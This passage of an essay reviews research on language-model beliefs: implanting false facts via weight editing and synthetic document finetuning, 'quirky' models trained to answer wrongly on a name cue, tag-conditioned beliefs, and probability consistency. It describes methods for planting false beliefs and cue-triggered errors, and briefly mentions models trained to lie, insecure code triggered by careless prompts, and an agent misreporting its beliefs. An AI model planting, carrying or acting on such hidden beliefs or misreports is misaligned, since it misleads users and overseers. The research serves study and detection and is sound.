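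Mechanistic editing changes the weights directly. The researchers split the description into single claims and wrote each as a replacement, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F". Their editing method, AlphaEdit, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table. The vector at the last token of the subject serves as a key *k*, and multiplying it by W retrieves a value. The edit adds a matrix Δ so that

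(W + Δ)*k* = the new value

while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible.

Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, instead trains the model on a large amount of invented text that treats the fact as true. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens on a single fact. They put a short marker at the start of each document, mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the model to predict all of this text except the marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

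### Whether the fact spreads

A model can repeat a fact without ever using it. The researchers therefore set tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The estimate takes several steps:

1. Cakes bake at 450°F.
2. Bakeries therefore run their ovens hotter than they would at 350°F.
3. Hotter ovens wear out sooner.
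4. Bakeries therefore replace more ovens each year and spend more on them.

Suppose some bakeries own 1,000 ovens that cost $20,000 each. (These numbers are invented.) The yearly cost of replacing them is

number of ovens × price ÷ lifetime in years

This comes to $2 million if an oven lasts ten years, or $2.5 million if the extra heat shortens its life to eight. A model that answers "450°F" when asked but bases its budget on ovens lasting ten years has not combined the implanted fact with its other information about ovens. Stalnaker's explanation of missed consequences would fit this case well, with the two premises in different fragments.

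Another model judged whether each answer agreed better with the false fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF both changed answers to these indirect questions, but editing mostly did not. One possible reason, given how AlphaEdit works, is that a question about maintenance budgets never produces the vector that served as the key for "cake baking", so the model never retrieves the new value.

Editing had the same weakness with simpler facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark to test whether an edit also changes related facts as it should, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these changes. Later work on the problem includes *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

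SDF's success on the oven question is weaker evidence of inference than it seems. The descriptions behind the documents included some of each fact's implications, so the model may have read about worn-out ovens rather than inferred them. Slocum and colleagues found evidence pointing the same way when they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different they were from one another. When every document merely paraphrased the description, the model did just as well on direct questions as it did with varied documents, but it used the fact much less in related tasks, so the fact was partly isolated from the rest of what the model knew.

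*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the resulting shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### Holding on to a fact under challenge

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly the models held the implanted facts. They told the models that their training had included something false and told them to answer from common sense. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but SDF models mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false.

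Their transcripts include a false fact about a referendum in Kansas in August 2022. Voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion, by about 59% to 41%, but in the training documents it passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers showed the model a text repeating this false result, told it that another model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was wrong. The SDF model quibbled over the details of an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model immediately said that the amendment had failed.

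Longer reasoning did not help much either. The team put six of the facts into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to question what it knew. In one case, the model noted that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes, weighed this against 450°F and chose 450°F. It switched from one belief to the other partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

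The results for the gravity fact were different. The SDF model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false.

| Elicitation condition | Law available to the model |
|---|---|
| Given a physics problem to solve | Inverse cube |
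| Given a text stating the inverse-cube law, asked what is false in it | Not inverse cube |

This is closer to Lewis's beliefs about Princeton than the earlier cases are. In one condition the model applies a rival law rather than merely lacking the right one, and both conditions describe a task without mentioning the answer. The request to find a falsehood can't by itself explain why the model rejected the gravity claim, because the Kansas model got the same kind of request and found fault with something else. It would still help to know whether the model would also reject the correct inverse-square law if a text stated that instead.

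A false law of gravity was probably hard to implant because it changes so many other facts, whereas a false baking temperature for cakes leaves most of them unchanged. Under the inverse-square law, the time a planet takes to go round the Sun grows with its distance to the power of 1.5. Under an inverse-cube law, with circular orbits, it would grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would be 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years instead of 5.2^1.5 ≈ 12. A model trained on many texts that give the figure as 12 must ignore the conflict, explain it away, or give up either that figure or the inverse-cube law.

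Some of the paper's measurements fit this explanation. The probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked on most tests. Models usually began to answer in line with a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious facts. For one egregious fact, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 cut the share of answers in line with the fact from 80% to 50%.

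### Pretending and believing

An SDF model might only be playing along with its training documents. If so, it should stop when a false answer could hurt somebody. Slocum and colleagues tested this by comparing SDF models with a model that a system prompt had told to pretend a false claim was true. On ordinary questions, the pretending model went along with the claim. When a false answer could do harm, it went along much less often than the SDF models did, at least for subtle falsehoods and past events. There is therefore more evidence that SDF models accept these claims than that Gemma accepts its chakra answers, which nobody has tested in this way.

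The team also tried to produce acceptance by training a model on conversations that opened with an instruction saying the facts were false but the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer answered as if the facts were true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a part but did not change its ordinary answers. They have not traced this inside the network, but the result suggests that pretending and believing can be different states in a model, as they can in a person.

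Warning the model that a document was false did not have this effect, and weakened only the egregious facts. *Negation Neglect* reports a more striking version in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model from 2026. The training documents said that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, while repeatedly warning that the story was untrue. After training on documents like these for several invented claims, the model answered as if the claims were true 88.6% of the time on average, up from 2.5%. Yet models recognised a claim as false when they read the same documents in a prompt, so a model can understand a warning while reading and still fail to learn from it in training.

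### Whether implanted facts look like known ones

Slocum and colleagues next trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Both SDF and prompting usually met this test, except on the most egregious facts.

A prompted model readily drops the claim when challenged, so a probe that classifies the claim as true isn't measuring what most people mean by belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* makes a similar objection to an earlier set of tests for SDF, which also used a false fact in the system prompt as a comparison. It argues that this comparison reduces the tests to absurdity, because putting a fact in a prompt doesn't create the kind of belief that matters. It suggests that models have a collection of "belief-like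 behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs.

A stricter probe did separate most of the implants from real knowledge. The team used SDF to put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the probe classifies an implanted falsehood as false without having seen that subject, the falsehood must share some feature with other falsehoods that distinguishes them from truths.

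| Kind of falsehood | Example | When the 70B model had to find what was false in a text | Stricter probe on the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually missed it | Missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually missed it | Missed 3 of 5 |
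| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually missed it | Detected it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often found it | Detected it |

The probe detected subtle errors that the larger model usually defended. Some part of the model may still represent these errors as false, but Slocum and colleagues found that the probe used features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something sounds, as well as features for false statements. The invented documents also used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. The model may therefore represent the concrete fact as odd without representing it as false. The plausible facts that the probe did not detect passed a hard test, though only for linear probes at one layer.

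### Alice, Bob and a correct encoding behind a false answer

Two years earlier, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had deliberately trained a conflict into language models. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In one dataset, the models judged whether sums were correct. For Alice, they were trained to accept 37 + 15 = 52. For Bob, they were trained to accept a sum only if the first digit of the result was one too high, as in 37 + 15 = 62. Another dataset asked whether a city was in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's answer depended on whether the city was east of Greenwich. The team trained 96 of these "quirky" models, using 12 datasets and eight base models.

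They then trained linear probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. Like the opposite-day test with Gemma, this shows whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the one the model is about to give.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to give the correct answers. Early layers contained little useful information, and probes in later layers sometimes copied the model's output. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, the researchers took the earliest one whose AUROC on Alice's prompts was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, which is 0.40 above chance, they would choose the earliest layer with at least 0.88.

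To measure how much of the correct information survived in Bob's prompts, they calculated

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer's activations on his prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across the datasets, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap, calculated from the unrounded figures.

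The correct answer can survive even when the model doesn't need it to work out Bob's answer. On the hemisphere questions, the model could find Bob's answer from the longitude alone, and the best probe still recovered 92% of the gap, compared with 81% for addition. The correct sum might survive only because the model needs it, since Bob's rule for addition starts from the true sum.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the prompts were about what Bob thinks. The hemisphere question, for example, was "Does Bob think that" the city "is in the Northern hemisphere?" If Bob judges by longitude, the model's answer correctly reports his view, and the model can report his mistake without contradicting itself. It may represent both where the city is and what Bob would say about it. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not follow the model's output in Alice's prompts either, which suggests that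 the information behind both answers is available whichever name appears. So the fact that the correct answer can be decoded does not by itself show which answer the model believes, or that it believes both.

### Beliefs that depend on a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make one model believe any fact placed inside a special tag. They collected about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on hundreds of documents per fact, each starting with the fact in the tag. They also included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

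Researchers measured how often the model acted on a new fact in the tag without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rates were lower on facts from public datasets. When users pushed back, the model gave up its tagged facts more readily than models that had learned a single fact by SDF.

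Sutradhar and Roger also used a refinement of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, a false fact in the tag made these words appear much more often. In the trained model, a false fact had no more effect than a true one. A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag and raised its scores. The researchers warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the reward was close to what they were measuring.

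The tag clearly passes the first test drawn from Norby, since we can use it to predict which facts the model will act on before it responds. But the model might not have divided beliefs. The training documents always agreed with the tag, so the model could have learned a single general rule, that whatever the tag contains is true. Similarly, someone who trusts an almanac believes different things depending on which edition they have, without having two sets of beliefs. The model's weak resistance to push-back fits this reading, because a user who cites better authorities also gives it a reason to distrust the tag.

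### From trained division to ordinary training

The implanted facts produced different patterns. Training on paraphrases left gaps in the related tasks, similar to Jack's failure to name the person in 23-H. A plausible fact learned from varied documents behaved more like a single false belief, since the model used it in related tasks and defended it. The gravity fact was the only one for which the model gave opposite answers in two conditions without an instruction or name indicating which to give. Bob's mistakes were the most regular conflict, but his name gives the model an obvious reason to answer as someone else would.

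These experiments show that a network can encode a correct answer even when it has been trained to give a false one, and that it can apply a law in one task and reject it in another. They also let researchers test their methods, because the researchers know which beliefs they trained into the network. For example, a probe that can't recover the correct answers behind Bob's wrong ones is unlikely to find the truth where nobody has labelled the mistakes.

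Methods that work with Bob may not work elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues trained most of the quirky models with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. When they trained all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap on hard questions rather than 76%, averaged over the models they could compare. Light training may preserve the old encoding better than long training does. Cooney's lie detectors also worked poorly on models trained to lie.

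The experiments also cannot show how often such divisions arise on their own. Ordinary training text rarely contains 40,000 documents in a row that support the same falsehood, and the experiments had side effects that ordinary training may not have. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained by SDF on a single fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. But ordinary training and SDF are no longer wholly separate, since Anthropic has used SDF to align versions of Claude.

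In ordinary text, a claim and its correction more often appear side by side. The Sheeran result suggests that a model could learn a rumour from articles that debunk it, yet still recognise the rumour as false when reading them. Whether this happens outside the laboratory depends partly on how many other texts state the truth. The experiment used an invented Olympic victory, so it couldn't test the effect of those texts.

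Mallen and colleagues describe a case that would be easier to study. A model trained on a mixture of good and bad code may learn to write insecure programs when the code in its prompt looks careless. The quality of the code would act as the cue, so the prompt would not need a name like Bob. Researchers could train a probe to recognise security flaws in careful code, then test whether it also detects the flaws the model writes after careless code. If it did, they could ask the model to review its own program. If the model pointed out the flaw it had just written, the knowledge would be available to it for reviewing code but not for writing it.

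## Whether one degree of belief predicts many answers

The earlier cases come mostly from researchers who were looking for conflicts, so they don't show how often a model's answers agree. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder instead test whether, in Egan's terms, a single map is enough. They ask a model many questions about the same case and check whether one number, which they interpret as its degree of belief, can predict the answers.

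### Sixteen questions about one case

The nine models tested range from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each judged 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and considers whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

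Each case came with 16 prompts. For a patient, three of them ask how likely the disease is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". Another simply asks whether to screen the patient. The other twelve set out a decision in three ways, each with four values of a number *r*:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 1/(*r* + 1).
- Accept or decline a bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
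- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case of the disease costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy patient.

These should all lead to the same choice. If *z* is the degree of belief that the patient has the disease, the bet is worth *zr* − (1 − *z*) on average, which is positive when *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The expected cost is *zr* without screening and 1 − *z* with it, so screening has the lower expected cost above the same threshold. The values of *r* were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The table works through two invented patients with *r* = 4.

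| Form of the decision | Patient with *z* = 0.25 | Patient with *z* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20% | Above it, so screen | Below it, so don't screen |
| Bet | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25, so accept | 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 = −0.25, so decline |
| Error costs | Not screening costs 1.00 and screening 0.75, so screen | Not screening costs 0.60 and screening 0.85, so don't screen |

### Inferring the degree of belief

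Nobody observes *z* directly. It is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from its effects. Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one value of *z* and that each yes-or-no decision depends on it as follows:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each prompt has its own α and β. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. The threshold the model actually uses is the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which is where the log odds of *z* equal −α/β.

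Suppose that threshold is 20%. With a β of 3, the model would screen the first patient in the table about 70% of the time and the second about 26% of the time. With a β of 10, the figures would be about 95% and 3%.

When a prompt asks for a probability, the formula assumes that the model's stated numbers scatter around *z*, and another parameter, φ, describes how closely they cluster. This puts *z* on the same scale as the model's stated probabilities.

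These restrictions keep the test from being trivial. A single number can have enough decimal places to encode any pattern of 16 answers, so a flexible enough formula could fit a model even if its answers were unrelated. Norby made a similar complaint about explaining behaviour by fragments.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters from most of the cases and kept 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They therefore never used the answers they were predicting to estimate *z* for that case.

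### What one number predicts

For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Their concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, was about 0.8 to 0.95. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, and their quality broadly rose with a general index of model capability.

The most capable models remained predictable when the researchers estimated the formula from two forms of the decision, or from two subjects, and tested it on the third. This is better evidence of a shared belief than a good fit to the kinds of prompts used to estimate the formula, because that fit could reflect a separate habit for each kind of prompt.

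They also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. If a model used one estimate for stating probabilities and another for betting, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models.

A researcher may not need all 16 prompts. In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, measured by how far concordance exceeded chance (0.50). For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%.

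Weaker models often used different thresholds for decisions that should have been equivalent, and many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet. Suppose a model screens patients above 20% but accepts the matching bet only above 30%. It will screen a patient with a *z* of 0.25 but decline the bet on the same patient, even though one degree of belief explains both choices. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to use their own preferences instead of a user's, so an odd choice may come from those preferences rather than from an odd belief.

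The prompts told every model to reason before answering, so a capable model may estimate a probability in its reasoning and then apply the rule in the prompt. Its answers would be consistent, but that might be because it did the same calculation 16 times instead of using a belief it already had. Concordance also compares one case with another, so if age strongly affected both a model's probabilities and its bets, the two would rank patients similarly even if they differed about some individuals.

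### When instances reason differently

The reasoning itself can change what a model concludes. Smolin and Wilder studied this by branching. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases in each subject five times, without asking for a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 25 answers per case. They then calculated

share due to reasoning = variance between branches ÷ (variance between branches + variance within branches)

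For example, suppose the average answers in five branches are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Their variance (the average squared distance from their mean of 20) is 50. If the variance within each branch is also 50, the share due to reasoning is 50 / (50 + 50), or 0.5. The measured shares were typically around 0.5, so the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

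This is half of the variation within a case, which may be much smaller than the variation between a healthy patient and a very ill one. Answers from one branch usually helped predict a model's behaviour in another, but answers from the same branch predicted it better, sometimes much better. Instances of a model therefore start with similar tendencies but can end up with different degrees of belief.

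That doesn't necessarily mean the model is fragmented. Each instance read the same profile and then, partly by chance, considered different points, as two doctors with the same training could. The result matters more for deciding whether the model or a single instance holds the belief, because a degree of belief estimated from one conversation may poorly predict the model's answers in another where it has reached a different conclusion.

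### Models that bet against their forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B.

In one experiment, a model saw some of a person's medical measurements and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the rest and gave a new probability. Pal and colleagues also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been. Suppose a model starts at 30% and considers a glucose reading four times as likely in someone with diabetes, at 80% against 20%. Then

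new probability = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

If the model instead says 90%, its answers are inconsistent. The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama, a typical difference of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. In every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made the second probability a worse guide to the real diagnosis than the first.

In another experiment, the models gave probabilities for open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on them at the market's odds. A model that thinks an event has a 30% chance should bet against it if the market's odds imply 50%. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models' bets often matched less than half the time. But when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, the sides a model chose under the two rules had a correlation of around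 85–90%. Because the bets were consistent with one another but often not with the forecasts, the pattern looks more like two rows of an access table than like random answering.

The betting prompt also described the market as fair. A model might take this to mean that the market's probability was correct, and so have no reason to prefer either side. The forecasting prompt didn't mention the market, so the two conditions differed in information as well as task. But a model that moved its estimate only partway towards the market's should still have bet on the same side, so learning the market's odds doesn't easily explain all the mismatches.

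The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Pal and colleagues tested whether models were more likely to stand by an answer under challenge when they had been confident in it. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence from its token probabilities, but 0.64 when they sampled repeated answers instead. They acknowledge that poor measures of confidence may have caused some of the inconsistencies.

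The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and for many of the measurements they asked for a single letter with no reasoning. Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in weaker models. Smolin and Wilder's main test, like AUROC, mostly measures ranking, whereas the Bayesian test penalises a model if every probability it gives is too high.

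### What decisions reveal beyond the stated number

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the favourable result in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Wilder worked on this study too, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The team tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Each model estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in another.

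Their first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 30% probability of heart disease. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to have the disease, against 20% of those it rules out, its decisions reflect information that the stated 30% leaves out. The second test is whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose the disease as the stated probability rises.

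All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the real diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the other three models. For two of those three, the margin of error included no improvement. On the second test, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the pattern in one.

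The models' decisions therefore draw on slightly more information than their stated probabilities convey, much as Gemma could accept an answer that it would almost never produce. In the strongest models, the stated probability is still a fair summary of that information. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not prove that a model held the belief it stated, since a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report.

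### Probabilities that don't fit together

A model's degrees of belief in several claims can each be stable but inconsistent with one another. Yamin and colleagues checked for this by asking for a patient's overall risk and then for the risk with and without some further fact. For example, suppose a model estimates the overall risk at 20%, the chance that the patient smokes at 50%, and the risk at 30% for a smoker and 16% for a non-smoker. The overall risk should then be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 16% = 23%, not 20%. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical model, and no language model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

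Lewis might have passed Smolin and Wilder's test in the same way. His answers would presumably have fitted one degree of belief if he had been asked 16 questions about Nassau Street while standing on it. But his belief about the street conflicted with his beliefs about the railway.

Models also seem to be more coherent within one conversation than across several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as giving the same event the same probability however it is described. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within one dialogue, where they could see their earlier answers. But without reasoning, models still failed to update accurately on evidence.

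A bettor may gain little from forecasts that break the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) calculates the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's inconsistent forecasts. For GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, this profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and exceeded 1% in only 6 of 100 cases. The inconsistency was more than rounding could explain, but it is little evidence that the model held two opposed views of the market.

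Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take evidence into account in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world badly. Updating by Bayes' theorem carries errors in those probabilities into the result, so a model may do better by departing from it. Inconsistency with Bayes' theorem is therefore not enough to show that a model's beliefs are unsuited to acting well, or that it has two sets of beliefs.

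More capable models generally seem more coherent, but the trend depends on the measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. In Pal and colleagues' results, models that did better at diagnosing diabetes also updated more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On the betting questions, however, better calibrated models tended to place bets further from those implied by their token probabilities.

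### Neighbouring facts

*Illusions of Confidence?* uses yet another definition of coherence. Where Smolin and Wilder ask many questions about one claim, this study asks about the facts around it. For each of 2,000 facts, such as who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, it collected an average of about eight related questions. It then scored the model by

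score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for the related questions

If a model always gets the main question right and answers four related questions correctly in 90%, 90%, 80% and 10% of attempts, its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.50. The ordinary average of the four rates is 0.675, so a low rate on one related question reduces the score more than it would reduce an average.

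The study put misleading discussion by other AI agents before main questions that the models had answered correctly every time. The table compares the 35% of facts that had the highest scores with the 35% that had the lowest.

| Model | Accuracy lost, highest scores | Accuracy lost, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
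| OLMo2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |

A fact was therefore easier to dislodge if the model had less knowledge of the surrounding subject. But the score counts correct answers, so a model with a perfectly coherent set of false beliefs would score zero. The score measures how well pieces of knowledge fit together, and a low one may only mean that some related facts are missing.

This does not contradict Smolin and Wilder either. A model could give 16 consistent answers about a patient, then change all 16 after reading a misleading discussion. A single degree of belief would fit all 16 answers both before and after the discussion, but its value would change.

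### How much of the access table the test covers

The 16 prompts cover a small part of an access table. They are all in English, contain no long conversation and don't ask the model to take on a persona. They also supply the evidence about each case, so the model doesn't have to remember anything about the patient, and a failure like GPT-4's with Mary Lee Pfeiffer is unlikely to appear. Smolin and Wilder leave multi-step tasks for later work.

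To find a division between contexts, researchers would have to test the model in those contexts. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to each of two false claims, one about chakras and one about sound in space. After a long conversation about chakras, like the one that reversed Gemma's answers, it assigns 90% to the chakra claim and still 5% to the other. One number per claim can't predict this, because the claims started at the same value and only one changed. With enough such claims, a second latent number should improve the predictions. That it didn't in the original experiment shows only that one number was enough for the prompts tested.

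Several mechanisms inside the network could also produce answers that fit a single number. For instance, Claude's two ways of handling the colour of bananas may be separate and still agree, because training pushes both towards the facts. Smolin and Wilder did not look in the models' activations for *z*, which is a quantity in a statistical formula.

Smolin and Wilder mention personas as possible holders of belief, alongside models and single instances, but their branching experiment compared only instances. Researchers could use the same design to test personas or languages. For example, they could replace the five pieces of reasoning with five personas and calculate how much of the variation in stated probabilities the persona explained. A small share would mean the model gives about the same probability in every role. A large share could still result from the model acting out each role,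 so researchers would also need to test decisions in which staying in character had a real disadvantage.

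## Which of the conflicting states, if any, is the model's belief

The seven cases involve different kinds of conflict, so one answer may not suit them all. The table compares an example from each.

| Case | What disagrees | Do we know what activates each state? | Does each state affect what the model does? | Would acceptance or missing access explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the prompt | Remembered "Apple" and copied "Google" | Yes, a repeated sentence activates copying | Yes | Neither is needed, because copying explains it |
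| Probe against answer | The probe's ranking and the model's reply | Not for the probe's ranking | Only the reply, as far as we know | Yes, missing access |
| Several truth directions | Probes trained on different statements | Partly: layer, negation, request to judge | Shown for some directions only | Neither is needed for negation, because match explains it |
| Different questions | Naming Tom Cruise's mother and naming her son | Yes, the direction of the question | There is only one state, since the second answer is missing | Yes, missing access |
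| Long conversation | Gemma's answers about chakras before and after | Partly | Unknown for the direction the probe reads | Yes, acceptance |
| Implanted fact | The law of gravity used in problems and the one assumed in criticism | Yes, the task | Yes, each in its own task | Not missing access, but nobody has ruled out acceptance |
| Many decisions | Stated probabilities and bets | Yes, the form of the prompt | The inferred number predicts answers, but nobody has found it in the activations | Capable models show little conflict to explain |

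The gravity law is the best candidate for a case of two conflicting beliefs, so it is a useful test for any theory of which state is the model's real belief.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

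- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- Coherence: its verdicts are roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to sentences built with words such as "and" and "not".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it, as it would on a belief, to work out what to output.

A model can meet a standard of accuracy even if some of its beliefs are false. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and only later ask about monetary policy. But accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe has found beliefs. The true sentences in any practical dataset are also easy to check online, so an accurate probe could be tracking "true and easy to check online" rather than "true". When Herrmann and Levinstein added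 negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Researchers could test whether a model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" by pushing that representation towards falsehood and asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation.

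Uniformity is mostly compatible with fragmented belief. It concerns how a model encodes truth and falsity, and two fragments can share an encoding, just as Lewis could have drawn both his maps of Princeton with the same symbols. The gravity model might represent the inverse-cube law as true in one task and false in another along a single truth direction. This would be incoherent, but Herrmann and Levinstein require only rough coherence, and they leave open how consistent beliefs must be over time.

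The uniformity requirement counts against fragments that use different codes. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model with a piecemeal way of tracking truth would have beliefs in "some sense", but no single belief-like representation. They call the requirement pragmatic, because a theory of where to look for each belief could restore a useful kind of uniformity. A model could then come to meet the requirement without changing internally, because researchers had built better tools. Herrmann and Levinstein mainly want to know when it is fruitful to talk of belief at all, so this is less strange than it would be if their criteria were meant to settle what a model really believes.

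Gemma's chakra conversation is a harder case. The probe read generic facts accurately even on opposite day, but its readings reversed on chakras. Either Gemma's belief changed or the probe stopped tracking it, and the four criteria don't determine which. Herrmann and Levinstein tentatively suggest also requiring some beliefs to remain stable as new information arrives within a conversation. The probe's readings of Gemma would fail this requirement, since the conversation contained no real evidence about healing.

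### The state that controls the answer

Another answer is that the model's belief is the state that guides its output. On this view, information that a probe can read from the model but that never affects an answer is not a belief, however accurate it is.

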